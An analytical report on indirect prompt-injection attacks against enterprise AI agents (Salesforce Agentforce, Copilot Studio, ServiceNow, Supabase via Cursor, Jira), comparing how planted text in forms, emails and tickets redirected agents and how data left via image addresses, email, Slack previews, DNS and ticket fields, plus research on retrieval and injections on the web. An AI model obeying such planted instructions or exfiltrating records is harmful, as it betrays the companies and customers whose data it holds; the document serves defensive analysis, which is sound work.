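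According to CSO Online, Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but called the method of getting data out "configuration-specific". It pointed to its optional human-in-the-loop controls, which make an agent wait for a person's approval before it acts. Capsule objected that manual approvals defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. Its researchers blamed the underlying problem on insecure defaults and argued that outside input should never be able to change an agent's goal.

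Salesforce is right that the damage depends on the configuration, since an agent without an email action cannot send email. But it is normal for an administrator to add one to answer enquiries, and if approval is an extra setting, some administrators will never turn it on. Capsule's objection is strongest for agents that work through leads unattended overnight. It is weaker for the attack Capsule demonstrated, in which an employee was at the screen and had just asked about the lead. Asking that employee to approve emailing a hundred other people's details to a stranger would have taken a few seconds.

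Salesforce may have accepted part of this criticism. According to Claw Times, a spokesperson said after VentureBeat covered the flaw that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now enabled human confirmation by default for actions that send email. The only evidence for the new default is this remark, relayed by a small news site. It is also unclear whether the default covers existing agents or only new ones. Companies using Agentforce therefore have reason to check the setting on each agent before relying on it.

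PipeLeak's severity is also uncertain. CSO Online puts "critical" in quotation marks, which suggests the rating was Capsule's own, and reports that the flaw did not qualify for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft assigned a CVE to ShareLeak, the SharePoint flaw that Capsule disclosed at the same time. This difference may have more to do with how the two vendors handle such reports than with how serious the flaws were. If Salesforce attributes a leak to a customer's settings, it would see no defect in its own software to catalogue.

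### SalesBleed and the filter that misread addresses

Zenity reported SalesBleed to Salesforce on 1 June 2026, less than nine months after Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs. The attack started the same way, but the agent could read more data. Agentforce divides its work among specialised agents called subagents. In Zenity's test environment, the subagent for general CRM work could read accounts as well as leads, according to 三村 (2026) in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, a Japanese account of the findings. Accounts list the companies a firm deals with, including existing customers, so they are usually more useful to a competitor than a list of people who once filled in a form. The demonstration extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses.

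The attack sent the data out in an image address, as ForcedLeak did. The Trusted URLs filter should have removed any image from an unlisted domain. Antipov (2026) explains in the Russian report *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the filter mishandled some kinds of address. The filter and the software that displayed the reply parsed the same text differently, so the filter missed an address on the attacker's server and the browser sent a request to it.

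Many other filters have had this kind of weakness. When one program checks a piece of text and another acts on it, the check is reliable only if both interpret the text in the same way. Salesforce could correct the particular cases that Zenity found, but the corrected filter may still interpret some other unusual address differently from the browser. A sturdier design would have the filter parse each address, rewrite it in a standard form and pass only that version to the browser. Alternatively, the software could refuse to display images included in a model's output, which employees would probably miss very little when reading about leads.

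Antipov also reports that Agentforce could show the employee a notice that security policy had blocked the content when the request carrying the data had already gone out. The employee would reasonably think the protection had worked, and so would a security team relying on the same notice. They would have needed a record of outgoing requests to learn that the data had been sent.

### Slack as a way out and as a target

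Zenity found a second way to send stolen data out, through Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns. When someone posts a link in Slack, the service fetches the linked page to build a preview. If an agent posts a link containing stolen data, Slack's preview request sends that data to the linked server as soon as the message appears. Nobody has to open the link, and no employee's browser has to load an image.

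The third SalesBleed weakness involved Agentforce's standard Slack actions, one of which replies to a thread. According to Antipov, the agent could post such replies without asking the employee and without clearly showing who had triggered them. A planted lead could therefore make the company's own agent post a phishing message in an internal discussion. *Phishing* means tricking someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful link, so this attack needed a victim to click, but it did not need to move any data out. Employees learn to distrust email from strangers, but a reply from the company's assistant in a thread they are already reading looks like part of their work.

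Salesforce fixed the parts of SalesBleed at different times. 三村 and Antipov both write that, according to Zenity's report, Zenity confirmed the address-filter fix on 19 August, the Slack attribution fix on 20 August, and the complete set of fixes on 21 September. Risky Slack actions now require the user's approval by default. Poireault dates the address-filter fix to 18 August, perhaps because Salesforce made the fix a day before Zenity confirmed it. Poireault also writes that this fix remediated the issues, which is true of the image route, but the approval step for Slack posts came a month later.

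Of the two Slack changes, attribution presumably tells colleagues which employee's session produced a post. That helps an investigator find the conversation and then the planted lead, but it identifies only the salesperson who asked an innocent question, not the stranger who wrote the lead. A colleague's name might even make a phishing message more convincing. Approval lets the salesperson stop the post before anyone else reads it.

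If Salesforce did make approval the default for email actions after PipeLeak, the change evidently did not extend to every action that sends a message, since Zenity could still get a reply into a Slack thread without approval. Such gaps are predictable when actions are fixed one at a time. A broader rule would require approval for any action that sends text to another person through any service, and it would cover new integrations as soon as an administrator turned them on.

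### The three attacks compared

| | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder and publication | Noma Security, 25 September 2025 | Capsule Security, 15 April 2026 | Zenity Labs, 24 September 2026 |
| Trigger | An employee asks about the lead | An employee asks the agent to review or process the lead | An employee asks the agent to process a recent lead |
| Data reached | Email addresses of leads | Lead records in bulk | Leads and accounts, including deal sizes |
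| Way out | Image address on an expired but trusted domain | The agent's email action | Image address that the filter misread; Slack link preview |
| Reported to Salesforce | 28 July 2025 | No date in CSO Online | 1 June 2026 |
| Fixed | 8 September 2025 | Date unclear; a spokesperson says the scenario is fixed | 18 or 19 August 2026 for the filter; 21 September 2026 for the full set |
| Severity | 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, in The Hacker News | "Critical", apparently Capsule's rating; no CVE | No CVE, according to 三村 |
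| Salesforce's answer | Enforced Trusted URLs and re-secured the domain | Called the way out "configuration-specific"; reportedly made approval the default for email | Corrected the filter, attributed Slack posts and required approval for them |

Salesforce took six weeks to enforce Trusted URLs after Noma's report and sixteen weeks to complete the SalesBleed fixes. The SalesBleed work was larger, involving two products and three weaknesses, so the longer time isn't evidence that Salesforce had become slower. In both cases the researchers waited for the fixes before publishing.

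Three research teams successfully attacked Agentforce through the same form in about a year. Their findings don't show that Salesforce's agents are as easy to manipulate now as they were in 2025. A team that planted instructions in leads and saw the agent ignore them would have had nothing to publish, so the number of failed attempts is unknown. The teams also tested agents with different subagents and actions. PipeLeak needed an email action, and the Slack attacks needed a connection to Slack.

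The fixes that Salesforce and the press describe all concern what an agent can do after it has read a lead. They filter the addresses in its replies, require a person to approve its messages and show whose session sent them. None of them stops the agent from reading a stranger's text alongside its own instructions. The next team could therefore still use the form to reach the agent, and only had to find a new way to get data out or a way around the fix that blocked an old one.

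The findings also overlap in how data got out, since ForcedLeak and SalesBleed both hid it in an image address. Between those two findings, Salesforce had adopted a sensible rule, but it failed because the software that enforced it could misread an address. There is more hope of fixing this flaw than of stopping a model from following strangers' instructions, because programmers can test a filter against millions of odd addresses and correct each mistake they find.

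### What closing the exits can and cannot do

The main argument for closing exits is that it works even when the injection succeeds. Suppose the manufacturer's agent obeys every instruction a stranger plants. The stranger still gets no data if the agent's replies can show images only from the manufacturer's own servers and the agent has no other way to send anything out. Ordinary code enforces this rule, so it works whichever model the agent runs and however the planted text is worded. It also covers text that arrives by email or in a support case.

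Blocking images and links from unfamiliar sites also causes little disruption, since employees lose only a few of them and the agent can still read enquiries in full. Hiding the comments box from the agent would give stronger protection, but the agent could no longer tell a buyer with a large order from a student writing an essay. Given how often some current models follow planted instructions in tests, a company would be foolish to wait for better models before blocking these routes for data to leave.

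But the protection has to block every route out, because an attacker needs only one. The findings against Agentforce used images, email and link previews. Poireault describes the SalesBleed route as exfiltration through DNS, the system a browser uses to find the server for a domain name. If an attacker gets data into the domain name, the lookup alone can deliver it, even if the browser never fetches an image. Few administrators who approve an agent's access would expect a name lookup to send out customer data.

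Each new connection can give the agent another way to send data out. For example, it could send invitations through a linked calendar or share folders with outsiders through a linked file-sharing service. Antipov points out that the malicious record stayed in the leads table, so the attack could run again each time someone asked the agent about it. An attack that failed in March because the agent had no email action might succeed in June, after someone has added one. It therefore makes sense to search old leads for planted text before giving an agent a new action, as well as after a patch.

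If a sales agent has to reply to the address on the form, a filter that treats that address as suspicious will stop the agent from doing its work. The company can instead limit what the reply contains, for instance by having the agent choose among fixed templates or by keeping other customers' records out of its reach while it writes. Both measures would still help if the address belonged to an attacker.

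三村 makes the related point that Trusted URLs is one layer of defence and does not prevent prompt injection. An address filter would have stopped neither the phishing replies in Slack nor Prompt Mines, Zenity's earlier attack that altered customers' contact details through Einstein. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Salesforce confirmed to SecurityWeek that an attack of this kind on Einstein was fixed on 11 July 2025. If that was Prompt Mines, as the altered contact details suggest, the attack no longer works.

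Employee approval can protect records in a way that an address filter can't, provided the employee sees what will change. A salesperson asked to approve one new phone number can compare it with the old one. If the request covers 400 contacts and the screen shows only the name of the action, they will have little to judge it by, and after a few weeks of harmless requests they will probably approve it. The company could limit how many records an agent may change at once and keep the old values so it can restore them. It would still have to notice the damage, which may take longer than noticing a theft, because an altered phone number looks like any other until somebody calls it.

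## Findings through support inboxes, SharePoint forms and tickets

Besides Salesforce's lead form, researchers have used an email and a form entry to redirect agents on Microsoft software, and support tickets to redirect agents on ServiceNow and Supabase software. In both Microsoft cases, the outsider's message started the agent, so the attack did not have to wait for an employee to ask it a question. In the ServiceNow and Supabase cases, the attacker could read the ticket afterwards, so the agent could leak data just by writing it there.

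### A support inbox in Copilot Studio

In 2025, Zenity attacked a copy of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey & Company had built in Copilot Studio and Microsoft had showcased on its official YouTube channel. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* calls the copy a simplified replica. The original looked up missing customer details in several databases before forwarding each request to the right representative. Zenity connected its replica to Salesforce instead and gave it a small file of account owners.

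Any email that reached the inbox started the agent, so a single message was both the trigger and the injection. Zenity's researchers first got the agent to email them the names of its files and tools. In their next message, they asked for the account-owner file by name, and the agent emailed back the whole file, roughly ten rows. In another message, they told the agent how to use its Salesforce tool, and it returned dozens of customer records, as many as would fit in one email. The replies took seconds, and no employee was involved.

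This inbox was more useful to an attacker than a contact form, because they could read the agent's reply, change the wording and try again a minute later. Zenity's researchers needed those replies, because their later messages used names revealed in earlier replies.

Zenity describes the result as the theft of the company's entire CRM, but its researchers received only dozens of records from a test system. An attacker could presumably have requested more batches, but a monitoring system could have noticed a long run of large emails to one outside address. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the report sobering, despite admitting an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many overstate their case.

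The replica shows what Copilot Studio allowed at the time. It doesn't show that McKinsey's own agent leaked anything, and that agent may have had limits that the replica lacked. Zenity does say that McKinsey's agent, like the replica, let any email trigger it.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated it critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft did not say what it had changed. Zenity found that its prompts no longer worked, and inferred from its tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, a model that examines incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. If so, an email that got past the classifier could still make the agent do everything it could do before the fix. Zenity argues, plausibly, that an attacker can always find another wording, but its report doesn't show a reworded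 email getting past the classifier.

Zenity advises listing the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. This would work for an inbox that only suppliers or colleagues use. A support inbox has to accept email from customers the company has never heard from, so a list of approved senders would block legitimate requests.

Limiting who the agent can email looks more practical. By Zenity's description, the agent only needed to forward requests to the company's own representatives. If its email tool had refused every outside address, the agent could still have done that work, and both thefts would have failed however the attacker worded the message.

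### ShareLeak and the safety check that did not stop it

On 24 November 2025, seven months after Microsoft fixed the inbox attack, Capsule found another way into Copilot Studio, through a comments field on a SharePoint form. Capsule named it ShareLeak. *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), diyhaven858's repost of an article from the technology site VentureBeat, gives a fuller account.

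Submitting the form started the agent. Capsule had written the comment to look like a system message, and Copilot Studio added it to the agent's standing instructions without sanitizing it. The agent then searched its connected SharePoint lists and used its Outlook action to email customer data to the attacker. CSO Online reports that the data included names, addresses and phone numbers.

In this test, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but did not stop the data from being sent out. The company's data-loss prevention software, which is meant to catch outgoing sensitive information, did not flag the email because the agent had sent it through an action it was authorised to use.

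Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. It then assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-21520, with a score of 7.5 out of 10. Microsoft runs Copilot Studio on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

The evidence suggests that data did not keep leaking after the patch, although Claw Times says the patch "didn't hold" and VentureBeat's headline could easily be read the same way. Claw Times's only support is VentureBeat's sentence about the safety mechanisms, which concerns Capsule's testing. Neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online describes a test after 15 January. VentureBeat also advises companies to look for signs of an attack between 24 November and 15 January, a period that would make little sense if the hole had stayed open.

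Microsoft's entry in MITRE's public catalogue, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), links to a patch and mentions no later leak, although Microsoft updated it as recently as April. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), which reproduces the advisory data, lists an official fix and no known exploitation. A safety check therefore most likely noticed the attack before the patch existed but failed to stop it. None of these accounts shows whether a differently worded comment would get past the patched version.

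The suggested search period probably starts too late. Capsule discovered the flaw on 24 November, but somebody else could have found it earlier. A company that wants to check its records would do better to start from the day it connected the agent to the form.

Flagging a request without blocking it can be reasonable, because honest customers sometimes write things that look like injections, and a filter that blocked all of them would lose real enquiries. But the email tool could have held any flagged reply until an employee reviewed it. This would have delayed the reply but kept the data inside the company.

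The score reflects how little the attacker needed. According to MITRE's record, the attack required no account and no action by a victim. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added that an attacker could automate it. The score counts the loss of confidential data but not the alteration of data, which fits an attack that only read lists and sent email. An agent that could also edit those lists would have faced the further risk of altered data, which the 7.5 does not measure.

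Microsoft filed ShareLeak under command injection, which covers flaws in which a program fails to neutralise special characters before passing text on as a command. The label fits one part of the attack, because Capsule's comment imitated the format of a system message and a programmer can strip that format out of form entries. It fits less well when a comment gives its instructions in ordinary sentences.

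Capsule called the decision to assign a CVE to this kind of flaw "highly unusual", though Microsoft had already assigned one to EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Capsule also had a reason to attract attention, since it announced its public launch and $7 million in funding on the same day that it disclosed ShareLeak and PipeLeak (Capsule Security, 2026). Microsoft confirmed the flaw, so the evidence for it does not rest on Capsule's word alone.

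### ServiceNow's agents that enlist other agents

Microsoft treated both of its cases as flaws to fix. Costello of AppOmni reported to ServiceNow that an agent reading a ticket could get other agents to carry out an attacker's instructions, but ServiceNow said its software was behaving as intended.

The attack depends on a feature called agent discovery in Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI tools. If an agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the orchestrator looks for another agent that can. According to AppOmni, this requires three conditions, all of which hold by default: the underlying model supports discovery, the agents belong to the same team, and each agent is marked as discoverable. ServiceNow automatically puts agents in the same team when an administrator deploys them to the same chat assistant, often without the administrator realising it.

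Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One reads incident tickets and sorts them into categories. The other can read, create and update records in any table of tasks. He also created a low-privilege account that could file tickets but not read anyone else's.

From that account, he filed a ticket. In its description, he instructed any agent reading it to fetch the description of a different ticket and copy it into this one, and added that the agent could ask other agents for help. ServiceNow's access rules stopped the low-privileged account from opening the other ticket directly. But when the administrator ran the sorting agent, the agents followed the instruction and copied the protected text into the new ticket, even though ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. The account's owner could then read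 the text by opening their own ticket.

In other tests, Costello got an agent to give an attacker's account the administrator role and, when the system could send email, to email the contents of records to an outside address.

In Costello's test, the low-privileged party was the person who filed the ticket. Both agents had the administrator's access because Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, unless an administrator configures them differently. The second agent was more dangerous because it had tools for changing records. Reports of the finding can give the wrong impression of how the privileges worked. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, for example, describes malicious low-privileged agents that recruit higher-privileged ones.

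AppOmni and ServiceNow agree on most of the facts. AppOmni's Costello says in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default options. He also writes that the attack depended entirely on settings that a customer controls. ServiceNow updated its documentation to explain those settings. The two companies disagree about how alarmed customers should be and, more fundamentally, about who is responsible for making the settings safe.

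ServiceNow has a reasonable case for keeping agent discovery. Customers want agents that can pass work to one another, because otherwise somebody has to plan every combination in advance. An administrator can turn discovery off, split the agents into separate teams or require a person to supervise their tools. Removing the feature would also affect customers who use it safely.

The case against ServiceNow rests on its default settings. An administrator who deploys two ready-made agents and keeps those settings hasn't misconfigured anything in the usual sense. Better documentation helps those who read it, but the people most at risk don't know that their agents can communicate with each other. ServiceNow intended each part of the system to work as it did, but it presumably didn't intend to let users read tickets that the system's own access rules barred them from seeing.

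AppOmni says that these attacks work only when an agent's tools run without supervision, and that a setting which forces all of an agent's tools to run unsupervised is off by default. It does not say whether the tools in the two ready-made agents start out supervised, which makes it harder to judge how much the defaults are to blame. If they do, a customer had to turn off supervision before the attack could work; otherwise, the customer only had to keep the settings ServiceNow supplied.

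AppOmni recommends supervision for any tool that can change records or send email, so that a person reviews each action before it happens. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, objected when Salesforce gave similar advice about PipeLeak. "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent", he told VentureBeat. AppOmni's advice doesn't require approval of every operation, though. The sorting agent could still read and categorise tickets by itself, and the administrator would see a request only when an agent tried to edit a record. An administrator who had asked for a ticket to be sorted would have good reason to question a request to paste another ticket into it.

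AppOmni also advises customers to put agents in separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs. The sorting agent could still follow a planted instruction, but it would have no other agent to call on for help. AppOmni's monitoring recommendations deserve more caution, since the company sells a product for monitoring ServiceNow's agents and promotes it in the same article.

### Tickets that developers' agents read

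Software developers often have much more access to a company's data than support workers, whose access is usually limited. Developers now use agents that can read support tickets alongside code and databases.

Supabase, which hosts databases for other companies' applications, became the main example in the summer of 2025. For a demonstration, the security firm General Analysis connected Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, to a Supabase database. It made the connection through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a widely used standard for giving agents access to outside tools and data. The database held messages that customers had sent through a support form, as well as a private table of secret tokens, which work much like passwords.

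*When AI Has Root*, by Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software, reports that customers could create only their own tickets and messages, while support workers could read and answer tickets but could not access the private tables. The database enforced both limits through *row-level security*, rules that determine which rows each user can see. The developer's agent connected through a special role that bypassed those rules.

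General Analysis planted instructions in a customer's support message. When a developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent read the message, queried the private table and wrote the tokens it found into the same ticket, where the customer could read them. Pomerium notes that the agent broke no database permissions.

The planted message would have been much less useful to the attacker if the agent that read it had only a support worker's access. The agent might still have followed the instruction, but the database would have rejected its query. The company had already limited what its support staff could see, but the developer's connection bypassed that limit.

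Willison (2025) points out that a single MCP connection supplied all three parts of his lethal trifecta, including a way to write data where an outsider could read it. The three attacks through Salesforce's lead form needed an image, an email or a link preview to get data out. In this attack, the agent only had to edit a database row, which a filter on web addresses would not detect. A read-only connection would have blocked this route, and a developer who only wants to list tickets doesn't need permission to change them.

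General Analysis headlined its report with the claim that Supabase's MCP connection could leak a customer's whole database. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes the finding more narrowly, as a risk to developers who combine a default connection, Cursor and a table that customers can write to. Both descriptions are fair. The demonstration required a particular setup, but developers could easily create it without noticing, and a role that bypasses row-level security can reach every table.

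Supabase replied on the forum Hacker News that it was working on finer permissions that would let a developer choose which Supabase services an agent may use and whether it may write to them. It also planned clearer warnings for people about to connect a model to their database, and a model to detect injection attempts, though it admitted that detection would not be a perfect solution. It had already begun to mark query results as data. The finer permissions address the problem most directly, because they still apply when the agent follows the planted instructions.

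Supabase also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's process for reporting flaws or replied to its messages. The complaint is fair if accurate, because early notice lets a vendor warn its customers before attackers read about the problem, but it has no bearing on whether the attack worked.

Two other demonstrations from the same summer used Atlassian's ticket software. In one, Cato Networks, a network-security company, acted as an outsider and filed a ticket containing an instruction through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's service desk. When a support engineer used an AI assistant to handle the ticket, the assistant fetched internal data with the engineer's access and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. As in the Supabase demonstration, the outsider used the same ticket to deliver the instruction and receive the data.

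Zenity's demonstration combined Cursor with Jira, Atlassian's system for tracking development work. Many companies copy customers' support requests into Jira so that developers can fix the faults they describe. An attacker could plant text in a ticket without direct access to Jira, because the company's own automation copied the request there. When a developer asked Cursor to deal with the ticket, the planted text could make the agent search the developer's own files for secret keys and send them to the attacker. Jira's permissions could not limit what the agent did on the developer's computer.

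### Who starts the agent, and whose access it uses

| | Copilot Studio inbox | ShareLeak | ServiceNow | Supabase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the agent | The attacker, by sending an email | The attacker, by submitting a form | An administrator who wants a ticket sorted | A developer who asks for recent tickets |
| Whose access it uses | Connections built into the agent | Connections built into the agent | The administrator's | A database role that bypasses row-level security |
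| How data leaves | Email | Email | The attacker's own ticket, or email | The attacker's own ticket |
| Does a person see the action first? | No | No | Not if the tools run unsupervised | Depends on how the developer has set up Cursor |
| Vendor's answer | Fixed it, without details | Patched it and assigned a CVE | Intended behaviour; updated its documentation | Planned finer permissions, warnings and detection |

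When a stranger's message starts the agent, nobody is there to approve its actions. A company could add an approval step to its support inbox, but an employee would then have to watch a process that the company automated to save that employee's time. Fixed limits on the tools suit these agents better. For example, a rule that the agent may email only colleagues works at any hour and remains just as effective when an attacker tries repeatedly.

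When an employee has to start the agent, the attacker must wait, and the agent may never read the planted text. But the attacker can gain more, because the agent may have the same access as the employee who runs it. Costello's planted ticket was valuable because an administrator's agent read it. A simple way to reduce this risk is to have someone with an ordinary account sort the tickets, since reading incident reports rarely requires the power to appoint administrators. A stricter design would limit the agent to data that the person who filed the ticket could already see.

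Approval is more useful in these cases because an employee is already present, but its value depends on what the screen shows. A developer who asks for recent tickets may expect the agent to query the database, and a second query right after can look like part of the same job. To catch the theft, the developer has to read the query and notice that it names a table of tokens. Cursor could make that easier by letting the agent read the tickets table without approval and asking for approval only when it tries to query another table or write data.

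## Why researchers keep choosing this route, and whether attackers do

Between the summer of 2025 and September 2026, six security companies published at least ten attacks that began with text in a form, a support inbox or a ticket. Zenity published four of them and Capsule two. The features that attract researchers to these records are fairly easy to list, though some explain why the attack is dangerous better than why it is popular. It is harder to establish whether criminals use the route too.

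### What draws a researcher to a contact form

The lack of a login doesn't explain why a researcher would prefer a public form, because anyone can also send an email or put up a web page without an account at the target company. It does help a researcher avoid one objection. If an attack starts with a stolen password, critics can object that the attacker was already inside. But Costello's finding was worth publishing even though he needed an account to file his ServiceNow ticket.

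A bigger reason for researchers' interest is that companies need to hear from strangers. A company can stop an agent from browsing the web or opening files from outsiders, and many employees would manage without either, but it can't take down its contact form without losing customers. Salesforce's fixes all left the form open, which is probably why researchers keep returning to it.

Planted text also stays in the database until someone deletes it. This helps an attacker, who may have to wait weeks for an employee to ask the right question, but it probably matters little to a researcher, who submits the lead and then acts as the employee a few minutes later.

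The agent's broad access matters to both researchers and attackers because it determines how bad the result looks. Hijacking an agent that can only summarise one enquiry would make an unimpressive demonstration. According to Poireault, Zenity's researchers stressed that they could have used the lead they planted for SalesBleed to request anything the agent could query.

A flaw that attackers can exploit without an account also scores higher on CVSS. ShareLeak scored 7.5 (high). By the scale's published formula, it would have scored 6.5 (medium) if the attacker had needed an ordinary user's account. A high score helps a researcher get attention, but it can't be essential, since researchers published PipeLeak and SalesBleed even though neither received a CVE.

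Convenience is probably another reason. A researcher can set up a test CRM, put a form on a web page and act as the stranger, the administrator and the salesperson in turn, without touching real customers' data. The drawback is that the researcher also chooses the configuration. Zenity's attack on contact details, for instance, needed a write action that Einstein doesn't have by default.

### The retrieval barrier

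The remaining explanation is that a person or a scheduled job will routinely read a new record. This matters because text planted in a large collection of documents usually goes unread.

Many AI systems search such a collection by meaning. An *embedding model* turns the user's question and every document into lists of numbers, and the software measures how closely each document's list matches the question's. Only the best few matches enter the language model's context. An attacker's document therefore has to outrank nearly all the legitimate ones before its instructions can have an effect.

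Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how hard it is to get a planted document retrieved. They used 11 public collections of about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each, on subjects such as finance and medicine. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one document and checked whether it ranked in the top five results. A document that contained only the attacker's instructions never did, in any collection. This makes sense, because instructions to an AI system have little in common with a question about tax.

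Putting the expected question at the start of the planted document helped, but in one collection of arguments it worked only about 20% of the time. The researchers then wrote a program that tries thousands of short strings, keeps those that bring the document closest to the question, and generates new ones from them. With five to ten tokens added this way, the planted document almost always reached the top five in seven of the collections. For OpenAI's embedding model, the search cost about $0.21 per question.

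The main obstacle to the attack was competition from legitimate documents. In the largest collection, the fifth-best legitimate document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 (where 1 is a perfect match) when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. The size of the collection made no visible difference.

Getting planted text retrieved is hard, but a skilled attacker can do it if they can guess the question and know roughly which embedding model the target uses. A string tuned on one small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's. Chang and colleagues tested only search by embeddings, not systems that combine it with keyword search or re-rank the results, which might be harder to attack.

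They criticise earlier studies for avoiding the problem, for example by planting the text in the "latest email" and having the user ask about the latest email. They call this an idealised laboratory setting, but it is a routine way to look up sales leads. When a salesperson asks for new leads, the database sorts the rows by date and returns the newest, without comparing their text with the question. The attacker only needs to have submitted the form recently, and doesn't have to guess any wording or know anything about embedding models.

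Chang and colleagues did not test CRM queries, so this comparison is an inference from how such queries normally work. It may not hold for a support agent that looks through old cases for a similar fault, because that agent may well search by meaning, and the attacker would then face the same barrier. A salesperson might ask only for large prospects in one region, though the attacker can usually type a region and a company size into the form. When the submission itself starts the agent, as in ShareLeak, the attacker's text reaches it without a search.

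### Email, web pages and shared documents

Ordinary email has most of the advantages of a form. The best-known example is EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which also needed no account and no click. Hive Security, a security blog, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10, almost the same as ForcedLeak's 9.4, so a researcher seeking a high score had no reason to prefer a lead form.

The difference is how the assistant finds the text. When an employee asks Copilot about a project, the attack works only if Copilot retrieves a stranger's email along with the messages about that project. Chang and colleagues tested this with the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and ten questions the employee might have asked. Repeating the question in the planted email got it into the top five results every time in all but one of the tasks. Getting a planted email retrieved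 may therefore be easier in one person's mailbox than in a collection of millions of documents, although the attacker still has to predict the question.

The attack could fail even after an agent read the email. One task was to make the agent run a program that stole the user's login keys. A single agent running GPT-4o did so in 2% to 4% of trials, but the rate rose to as much as 80% when several agents shared the work. The researchers suspect that the agent that ran the program trusted a request from another agent without seeing the email that prompted it. ServiceNow's cooperating agents had a similar weakness.

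Instructions planted in a web page can reach any agent that visits it, but the attacker has little control over whose agent that is. An attacker who wants one manufacturer's customer list would do better to send that manufacturer a message. Shared documents are easier to aim at a particular company, but an employee usually has to accept a file from a stranger first. Job applications are an exception, because a company that advertises a job invites strangers to send it documents, just as it invites enquiries through its contact form.

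| Route | How the text reaches the agent | What the agent can typically reach | Who could count the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | The agent visits the page or finds it in a search | Whatever the visitor has connected to it | Anyone with a web crawler |
| Shared document | An employee opens it, or a search finds it | The employee's files | The company and its file-sharing provider |
| Ordinary email | A search of the mailbox finds it, or the employee asks about new mail | The employee's mail and files | The company and its email provider |
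| CRM record | A query for new records returns it, or the submission starts the agent | Many customers' records | The company and its CRM provider |

### Targets that make a clear demonstration

Security companies also choose targets that people will want to read about. A flaw in Salesforce or Microsoft software concerns thousands of possible clients, far more than the same flaw in an agent that one company built for itself. Attacks through business records are also easy to explain. AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, needed only a couple of sentences to explain the instruction Costello planted in a ticket. An attack that depended on the workings of an embedding model would be much harder to explain to a marketing director.

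Researchers also imitate attacks that have worked. After Noma showed in September 2025 that a lead form could be used to redirect Agentforce, other teams knew where to look and what to look for. The three attacks through that form are therefore not independent evidence that it is the weakest point in a company's defences.

The published attacks show that a stranger's text can redirect agents on several major platforms, and the vendors confirmed most of the flaws. But the number of published attacks doesn't measure how often criminals use this route. Criminals could be using another route more heavily, one that researchers find too dull or awkward to demonstrate.

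### What people have planted on the public web

Most of the evidence about injection outside research comes from web pages, because researchers can crawl them. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injection. They checked the matches partly by hand and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000.

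Website operators wrote 80.6% of these injections, and contributors such as job advertisers wrote another 17.6%. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from users who commented or posted on someone else's site, which is the closest match on the public web to a stranger filling in a company's form.

Few of the injections were meant to extract data. Khodayari and colleagues added injections from two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. Of these, 8,894 were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by telling them to produce nonsense, about 4,100 to stop them from reusing the page's content, and about 3,100 to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract information, and nine of those were aimed only at the system's own standing instructions. The apparent targets of the 13 included customer-support agents, which is some evidence that people have thought of attacking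 them.

The injections seldom worked. The researchers had 13 models summarise pages that contained 100 of them, and the models obeyed 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text and 1.1% when they received it as HTML. Small models obeyed 8% of the time with plain text. The researchers think the HTML helped the models resist because it contained clues that the site had hidden the instruction from human readers. A comment in a CRM record usually reaches an agent without such clues, so the plain-text figure is probably more relevant here. The models had no tools, and the test did not measure whether an agent would have done any harm.

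A search for known phrases also misses better-disguised attacks. It would catch a demand to ignore all previous instructions, but probably not a planted note that reads like company policy. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. They also mention *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, which describes disguised injections on live websites but doesn't estimate how common they are.

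Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 from the same public archive. Its researchers searched for familiar phrases, used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few attempts at theft, which looked like experiments by individual website owners. They saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

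Google's most quoted figure is a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages behind that percentage, so the rise could be from a very small base. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers can use their own agents to cut costs.

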